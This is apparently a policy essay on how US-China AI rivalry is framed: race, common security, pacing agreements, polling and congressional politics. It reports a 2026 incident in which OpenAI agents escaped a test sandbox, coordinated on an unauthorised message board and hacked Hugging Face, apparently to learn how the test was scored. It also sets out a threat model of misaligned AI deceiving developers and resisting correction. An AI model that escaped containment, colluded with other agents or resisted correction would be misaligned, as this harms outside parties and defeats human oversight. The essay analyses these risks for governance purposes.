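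Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise considers preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between China and the United States. The two governments can easily discuss this shared danger because neither has to admit that its own leading companies might cause a disaster.

Writing about military AI for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto cites a study of war games in which AI advice was biased towards aggressive escalation. More than 120 countries support a treaty to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, but the United States and a few other military powers oppose even discussing one. Quaranto therefore proposes that these powers begin with voluntary safeguards, since they share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation or disaster. Such safeguards could restrain how armies use AI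 but would leave companies free to develop more capable models.

### The case in *The Manhattan Trap*

Loss of control is a more awkward danger to share, because either country could create it alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use it as part of an argument against racing to superintelligence. They begin with what the advocates of a race already believe:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
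2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A government that sees its rival approaching such an advantage therefore has good reason to attack the project or steal its results.
4. Only a very rapid leap in capability is likely to produce so large an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A rapid leap also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
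5. If a system that could defeat any army escaped control, it would threaten the survival of the country that built it.
6. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a similar advantage over their fellow citizens, and could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.
7. A race is therefore so dangerous to everyone in it that each government should prefer that nobody races.

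A hawk cannot easily reject the first two premises, because without a decisive advantage there is much less to win, and China would not be racing for an advantage it didn't understand. Katzke and Futerman also consider how the United States might avoid the attack in the third step. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

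The sixth step gives governments a weaker reason to hold back, because a ruler who expects to be one of the few people in charge may find that prospect attractive.

If the argument is right, the two governments are in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Their payoff table seems to have two outcomes the wrong way round. With those swapped, each government gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, for racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even fairly poor verification would be enough to justify restraint.

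The threshold is that low only if losing the race is just slightly worse than taking part in it. A government that rates being left behind at −20 needs to be at least 72 percent confident that its rival will also hold back. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent subjugation probably rates being left behind about that low.

Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. They are optimistic about verifying an agreement on superintelligence, because they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres and to be separate from the civilian economy. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell their frontier models to the public, so an agreement would have to define where ordinary product development stops and a superintelligence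 project begins, which is hard to do. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make verification harder.

### Three risks of a race

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung take a similar view of racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but do not rely on the racers' own assumptions. They argue that a race carries three serious risks and that nobody can safely dismiss any of them.

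Losing is the simplest risk. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.

The second risk is war. The pressure to automate military decisions, which also worries Scharre, could extend to nuclear ones. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Each side may also overestimate its own strength, or strike early because it believes the balance is about to shift against it. Rendall and colleagues are uncertain how far this would go, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless computing unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

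The third risk in their argument is loss of control. Developers train an AI system by rewarding what it does, but they mostly can't tell why it does it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A very capable system with slightly wrong goals could therefore deceive its developers and resist correction, even if it has no hostility towards people.

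A race makes losing control of AI more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy. It also lets the least cautious developer decide how much risk everybody runs. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more. Rendall and colleagues think the stakes are so high that even someone who doubts a catastrophe will happen would be foolish to ignore the possibility, though they do not say it is likely.

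They are much less confident than Katzke and Futerman about limiting capabilities. They think better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so they would put more effort into making AI safe. Like Sheehan, they think each government has a selfish interest in its rival's precautions, so it has reason to publish what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

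Publishing research would slow AI development only if governments also decided to wait for the results. Limits on AI may not hold permanently, but if researchers need several more years to learn how to control superintelligence, a limit that fails after ten years could still be very valuable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced a cyberattack on its systems that "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not say whose system it was, and may not have known. About a week later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). During an internal test, the agents had escaped from an environment that OpenAI considered highly isolated and broken into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing their assigned task.

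METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

The incident supports part of the case for common security. It shows capable systems breaking rules in pursuit of a reward, as Rendall and colleagues describe, and harming a company that had no part in the test. The agents could as easily have attacked a company in Shanghai. But because they did not take over anything permanently or try to defeat an army, the incident provides little evidence about whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage or whether a future system could resist every attempt to stop it. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as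 models improved.

The White House at first said little beyond that it was monitoring the matter, as Revell (2026) reported two days after the disclosure in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. In September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described growing worry in Washington that AI programs could elude human control. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) recounts that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and cited warnings of existential risk in his inquiry. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting.

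Many American critics, however, treated the incident as one company's failure. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley proposed a familiar remedy, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. The state also sued in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

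Liability may make companies more careful, but it doesn't give governments a reason to reassure their rivals. The senators at the hearing were still divided over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

A scare of this kind could still help common security in a way that it would not help most other framings, because news of an escaped AI system makes the rival look like a fellow victim. News of a secret Chinese data centre, by contrast, makes restraint look naive. But it is hard to act before the fear fades. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed similar incidents that July and paused training on new models, but had largely resumed by early September.

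### "Pacing the frontier"

That detail comes from Conner, Murphy and Fritz's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), which proposed on 10 September that the two governments use the incident to start talking about the speed of AI development. It recommended that American officials begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and then take questions from the Chinese delegation. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the incident "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control might look like.

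They argue that this requires self-interest but no trust. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. They suggest that the party probably thinks it has its own companies under control and worries more about an American company rushing to release a model. If so, Beijing should want to know how Washington intends to prevent that.

They proposed five results for the September meetings. Some have since come about, at least in part:

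| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | The governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel, but have not published a definition of an incident |
| A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for pacing | No published definition |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A regular AI dialogue, without pacing as a stated aim |
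| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | Nothing published |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate accounts of their meetings |

Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) treated the dialogue and the channel as moving forward in late November. These require the least sacrifice of anything in the plan, but the parts that would provide for a slowdown in response to a danger are missing.

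The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from technological competition. Building on the other side's wording was shrewd, and defining the phrase would be useful. If the governments agreed, for example, that an AI system copying itself to outside computers counted as a genuine threat, neither could easily dismiss a report of such copying as a trick to slow its AI development.

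But the Center for American Progress does not say what pacing would consist of, such as a maximum size for training runs or a waiting period between models, or how either would be checked. It asks the two governments to have "real options" ready if human control begins to fail. The lack of detail makes the proposal easier to accept and leaves most of the bargaining still to be done.

The recommendation on research is more definite and closely follows the Palme Commission's reasoning. Conner and colleagues think America would sometimes gain by publishing its safety research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it in models that people download all over the world. They say that better control techniques give no country a lasting competitive advantage. That may be too simple, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers,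 began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful.

### If leaders don't believe it

Common security can restrain a government only if its leaders believe in the danger. In 1982 the Palme Commission could point to Hiroshima, while advocates of common security for AI have the Hugging Face incident and arguments about systems that don't yet exist. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They note that this has one advantage, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't start a war to prevent it.

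Avoiding disaster can also make people doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that after decades without nuclear war, governments behave as if deterrence could never fail. Similarly, if AI companies quickly contain the next few incidents, officials may conclude that control is easy. More incidents would make the danger more credible, but nobody can count on a survivable incident that is frightening enough to change policy.

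Two governments may also each believe the danger is real but doubt that the other does. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had named runaway AI as a risk before the May summit, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A technical briefing could help by letting each side judge how seriously the other takes the problem, as Sheehan expects talks in general to do.

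### If leaders believe it and race anyway

A leader who fears losing control of AI may decide that building it first is safest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States win without a fight, and that the United States would give up part of its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment.

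The reply is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, but a government could still be tempted to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that values only its own survival would do so. In the example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers at least as bad as an escape. Building is therefore the smaller risk, and an agreement would change the decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence by more than half.

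The incentive also depends on whose engineers each government trusts. Suppose American officials care only about loss of control, and think an American project would have a 10 percent chance of failing and a Chinese one 30 percent. They expect that building first would keep China from building at all. They should hold back only if that brings the chance of a Chinese project below one in three. If they thought Chinese safety work was nearly as good as their own, with a 12 percent chance of failure, anything below 83 percent would do. (These figures are illustrative.)

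Conner and colleagues suspect that Chinese officials reason the same way about the Americans. If so, each government could accept that loss of control is the greatest danger and still conclude that it has to hurry, because it thinks its own companies are more careful. Sharing safety research would weaken this reasoning by narrowing the difference each government sees between its own companies and the other's. So would showing each other how companies test their models, though a visit that revealed poor precautions would have the opposite effect.

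### Who slows down, and who pays?

Leaders who agree about the danger still have to decide what each country should give up. Governments accepted in a 1992 treaty that climate change threatened them all, and they are still arguing about who should cut emissions and who should pay. The INF Treaty avoided a similar deadlock because Gorbachev was willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Reagan. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems likely to make such a large concession on AI.

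Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it is hard to reconcile with common security, because a country that makes its rival feel less safe to get a deal gives that rival a reason to want independence from its goods and technology. The threat would also link arms talks to other disputes, which the Palme Commission warned against.

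In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel argues that the American focus on catastrophic risk in talks with China has been counterproductive, since it leaves China free to offer other countries a more hopeful vision of AI. He also points out that the hazards of a new technology affect some countries more than others. A government that expects to suffer less from an accident, or to gain more from AI in the meantime, will be less willing to slow down. Beijing's use of the phrase "common security" adds to the suspicion in Washington that the doctrine serves one side.

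A temporary stop would be easier for the United States and China to accept than a permanent ceiling. If both halted their largest training runs for, say, three months after a serious loss of control in either country, the United States would still be ahead when work resumed, but China would be free to catch up. The United States would not have to defend a rule that made its lead permanent. The two governments would still need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and check that the training had stopped. They might also have to protect a country that reported an accident from blame, because a company whose mistake would halt the whole industry has a strong reason to hide it.

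## How voters and politicians respond to the framings

An American president who wanted to halt large training runs jointly with China would have to explain the idea to voters who have heard for years that the two countries are racing. The best direct test of how they might react is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. GovAI, a research centre then based at the University of Oxford, published the results in 2019.

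### A test of race messages

In the experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group read nothing else. The other respondents each read one of three short news articles:

- One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
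- One warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

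The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. It did not clearly raise support for cooperation, and the other two articles had little effect on either answer. This is fairly weak evidence that warnings work. Three articles and two policies made six comparisons, and if no article had any real effect, the usual statistical test would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The small effect of Hawking's version of the same warning is also odd. Respondents may have cared more about what Musk thought, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted them from the danger of war.

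The experiment can't show what happens when politicians stop talking about an arms race, because every respondent had just read that one was beginning. Reading this first may also be why the article about staying ahead of China had so little effect.

Most people did not treat military investment and cooperation as opposites. Their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). People who read the Musk article were more likely to see a choice between the two. If that result is real, a warning may work better when it makes clear what racing puts at risk.

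Researchers do not seem to have repeated this test on a large sample since ChatGPT appeared. Small online experiments can't settle the matter, because if only 50 people read each message, the share who agree with a policy could easily differ by as much as 20 percentage points between two groups by chance.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in the United States and China, to choose between pairs of imaginary AI rules. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. The other two features mattered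 about a quarter as much.

Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. This is a problem for advocates of common security, because the United States and China would have to agree on limits and their publics are the least drawn to international ones. The results are more encouraging for those who want each country to set its own safety standards. However, respondents weren't told that a rule might help a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly they would still prefer safety if they were.

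### What Americans tell pollsters

Recent American polls mention the rivalry. Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), both asked how much American leadership matters. The polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead, as Swartz (2026) describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words.

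| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence"? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How much does American leadership in AI matter, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest")? | 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
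| Change Research, in Swartz | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Would you rather have stricter AI rules, even if the lead might pass to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND concluded that the public gave "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win in AI. Its figure of 72 percent is close to the 77 percent of Pew respondents who thought leadership at least somewhat important. Pew's other figure, 43 percent, is much lower, but much of the apparent difference comes from where one draws the line between caring and not caring.

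In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think so, by 54 percent to 34 percent. Older Americans vote more regularly, so voters probably care more about the race than the public as a whole.

The RAND and Pew questions did not ask people to give anything up, so someone could rate American leadership at 9 out of 10 and safety at 10. If 77 percent of Americans value leadership at least somewhat, and more than half would risk it for stricter rules, then at least 27 percent must do both, assuming the two samples represent the same public, which is only roughly true. An earlier Change Research poll, of 2,299 voters in March 2025, found majority support both for keeping America's lead and for stricter rules that might make American companies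 less competitive. Even among Republicans in the April 2026 poll, more wanted regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned losing the lead.

Voters' expectations about AI may explain some of this. In another Change Research poll, of 1,741 voters in February 2026, 70 percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43 percent expected a change for the worse and 25 percent a change for the better. People who expect little good from a technology may not mind much if another country gets more of it.

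The idea of "ceding the lead" is also out of step with public opinion, since few Americans think they have one. In Pew's survey, only 12 percent thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. A voter who believes China is already ahead wouldn't see stricter rules as putting a lead at risk, but might think they would make it harder to catch up.

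### How the wording helps

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, polled 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could choose it as the tougher option.

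The result is still useful to politicians because it suggests that caution is popular when it comes with a security argument. In the same poll, 50 percent wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to beat China. The more popular option keeps American dominance but uses it to prevent powerful AI instead of racing to build it. The Chinese government would like this option much less than American voters do.

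*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar survey result from March 2026. The survey deserves less weight because it was commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations, whose members have reason to want limits on AI, although Change Research's forced-choice question and the seven-country experiment support the same conclusion.

"Stricter rules" could mean two weeks of testing or a ban on larger models, and respondents probably had different things in mind. The AI Policy Institute had earlier found that 82 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down because of the risk of a catastrophe, while 8 percent wanted to speed it up. That question was about pace, not China. A better test of support for a mutual slowdown would ask about one that China had joined, describe how inspectors would check it, and then ask again after a report of Chinese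 cheating.

### Hawks and doves

Voters also judge a policy by who proposes it. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that his long record of anti-communism protected him when he made peace with a communist government. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this idea in a series of survey experiments.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran a survey experiment in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary president in 2027, described as either a hawk or a dove, and about rising tension with China in the Arctic. Half read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there. The others read that he had left things as they were.

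Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points but of a hawkish one by only 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost some. Voters were more confident that peace was in the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they saw a hawk who made peace as more moderate.

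The 23 points may not carry over to AI, because the imaginary president gave something up before China did anything in return, whereas most proposals for slowing AI have both countries move together. The closest match is probably a slowdown that America begins alone. An American testing requirement is hardly a gesture to China, and the polls suggest voters would like such a requirement whoever proposed it. Being hawkish would help a president more with a deal that lets China have better chips, because opponents could easily present the deal as a gift to China.

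Unlike the imaginary president, real presidents also have critics. *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) points out that many voters now oppose whatever a president of the other party does. It adds that a leader hawkish enough to reassure voters may be too hawkish to offer the rival anything it wants.

### The price of a treaty

Kreps and her colleagues' main study, *The Ratification Premium* (2018), uses a mathematical model and the history of American arms treaties, rather than an experiment, to examine what concessions a dovish president must make to get a treaty through the Senate.

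In the model, a politician values a level of military effort at (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f). Here m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about power abroad relative to spending at home. The value is highest when m = √(gf) − f. Suppose the rival spends 20 percent. A dove with a g of 0.8 would want to spend 20 percent, and a hawk with a g of 1.8, 40 percent. If the country now spends 30 percent, the dove would want to cut spending even if the rival cut nothing.

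Senators who understand this will learn little from a dovish president's signature. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will keep to a treaty, and the president knows whether it will. A hawk who would sign only if the rival were going to comply raises their estimate to 100 percent by signing, while a dove who would sign in either case leaves it at 50 percent. The dove therefore needs a hawkish senator with expert knowledge to say that the treaty is safe, and that senator can ask for something in return.

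The historical cases fit this reasonably well. Nixon agreed to new submarines and bombers while seeking support for the 1972 agreements, though he wanted them anyway. President Carter needed Senator Sam Nunn's support for the SALT II treaty, and Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had planned 3 percent but announced about 4 percent in December 1979, shortly before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances. President Obama got New START through the Senate in 2010 after promising $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal.

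| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | 76% |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I), 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | 100% |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51, rejected | 7% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 32% |

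These votes don't isolate the effect of a president's reputation, since the treaties and the periods also differed. Kreps and colleagues also note that partisanship can't be distinguished from sincere hawkishness by votes alone. But the concessions a Democratic president must make to get a treaty ratified have probably grown since 1963, and greater polarisation would increase them further.

The money Obama promised to win votes for New START went on modernising weapons whose number the treaty still limited. A similar deal could undo an AI treaty. If a president won votes for a ceiling on commercial training runs by promising the Pentagon a huge new computing programme, the country might end up with more powerful AI than before. Negotiators would have to make the limit cover whatever the hawks received as well.

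A president can bypass the Senate by making a deal that isn't a treaty, as Obama did with Iran in 2015. This avoids the extra concessions needed to win senators' votes, but the next president can easily drop the deal, as Trump did. The AI understandings with China aren't treaties either, so a later president could easily drop them too.

### Why politicians talk about the race

Many politicians talk about beating China, even though voters may prefer safety, partly because tough talk affects how voters see them. *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (Friedman, 2022) found in American election surveys that voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, and that this helps hawkish candidates even after controlling for whether voters share their views. The study did not find the same link with other personal qualities, such as compassion. A member of Congress might therefore gain by promising to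 beat China in AI even in a district where most people want stricter rules.

Politicians in both parties use the race framing. Abiri quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". They can agree on this because it commits them to so little. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) lists the policies that politicians have used this argument to support, including overriding state laws, building data centres faster, government purchasing and export controls. Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, used a comparison with China's high-speed railways to argue for quicker broadband permits.

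Companies also use the race framing to argue for what they want. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its 2025 submission on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about what winning requires. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its chips abroad, while Anthropic has used the danger of a Chinese lead to argue for tighter controls on those sales.

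The argument is well funded. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's "competitive edge". That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates friendly to AI and opposes policies it thinks would help China gain superiority. Transformer's main funder also supports work on catastrophic AI risk, so its account comes from one side of the dispute. However, the spending and the submissions are publicly documented.

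A company can benefit from an argument and still believe it, and companies can change their message. In May 2026, as the US and Chinese governments prepared to discuss AI, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a global system of governance that could include China, Axios reported. OpenAI had spent the previous year describing China mainly as the opponent.

### The reaction to the September calls

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, set out his view of AI well before Amodei called for slower development. In a March 2026 speech, he promised to "regulate only where we must" and to prepare the way for American dominance (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). A few days earlier, he and other Republican leaders had said that Congress needed to pass the administration's national AI framework to "beat China", according to *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy* (Salcedo,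 2026). Johnson could therefore treat the race as a reason to pass AI legislation as well as a reason to avoid it.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The reason he gave was that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He proposed a meeting with company leaders to find the right balance.

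Amodei had called for a slower pace, not a moratorium or a halt to training, so Johnson was rejecting a much stronger measure than Amodei had proposed.

Two days later Johnson went further. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him saying that companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. But if a moratorium would endanger every American family by letting China catch up, as he said, a voluntary slowdown by the leading American companies should too. His argument makes more sense as an objection to government regulation than to slowing down.

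He also said he expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI at their upcoming meeting and that they needed to "make commitments to one another", but he rejected an international agency. On the morning of 29 September he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, *I hope it's voluntary*, 2026). That afternoon he stood beside Trump and the company leaders at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described his position as a promise of "steady hands" but no legislation.

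Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less consistent, or perhaps had more to balance. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI that spring, Bessent replied that the real threat to safety was letting any other country set the global standard. In May, though, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that he was privately worried that the administration was moving too slowly on AI policy after Anthropic announced Mythos. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office.

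After the September calls, Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that America had to stay ahead (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He had already ruled out a pause, arguing that the Chinese would not pause. His statements leave room for testing, liability and talks with Beijing. They rule out only a unilateral American slowdown, although he does not seem to have proposed a joint one either.

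Trump's tone changed more than Bessent's. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

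Trump became more willing to say that AI is dangerous, which matters because a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to negotiate about it. But he kept the condition that America must stay ahead. A testing rule that delays releases by a few weeks might meet that condition, and so might a slowdown that China joined, but a long slowdown by America alone would not.

### From opinion to votes in Congress

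Polls show what people prefer, but a preference affects an election only if people vote on it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of a district's voters want stricter AI rules and 40 percent don't. If 2 percent of the supporters and 5 percent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the rules gains 1.2 percent of the electorate and loses 2 percent. The politician would lose votes by siding with the majority, even if companies spent no money on the issue.

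Arms control has rarely mattered much to voters. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Bargaining between the White House and a few senators decided whether the Senate approved it.

AI may become more important to voters because they encounter it at work, in their children's schools and in plans for data centres near their homes. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who leads a group called Humans First, is a prominent critic of the rapid spread of data centres. In *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), she calls for guardrails that protect children, workers and national security, "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Many voters seem to hold similarly mixed views. But someone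 who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills doesn't necessarily want limits on frontier AI.

Even when voters care about an issue, Congress may not vote on it. The Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, so Johnson can prevent a vote on a safety law that most members would support. The people who advise and lobby Congress may also differ from the public. In the seven-country experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

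Polls showed that Americans clearly preferred safety rules but were undecided about whether those rules should be international. Johnson's position in autumn 2026 was nearly the reverse, as he was unwilling to legislate for safety at home but quite relaxed about Trump and Xi making commitments to each other. Trump could make such commitments without a vote in Congress, and his successor could abandon them without one too.

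## How the framings are read in China

Any commitment Trump makes to Xi on AI also has to suit Xi. Americans who talk of a race usually assume that China's leaders want the same thing as Silicon Valley, and just as badly. If they don't, they may interpret the alternative framings quite differently from the Americans who proposed them.

### Is China racing to the same goal?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces passages in which he accepts that AI might one day let a leader keep its lead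 indefinitely. He denies that Beijing is acting on that possibility.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought today's methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for it. A Transformer article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote adds that China's main AI plan, "AI+", never mentions AGI. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led project would require.

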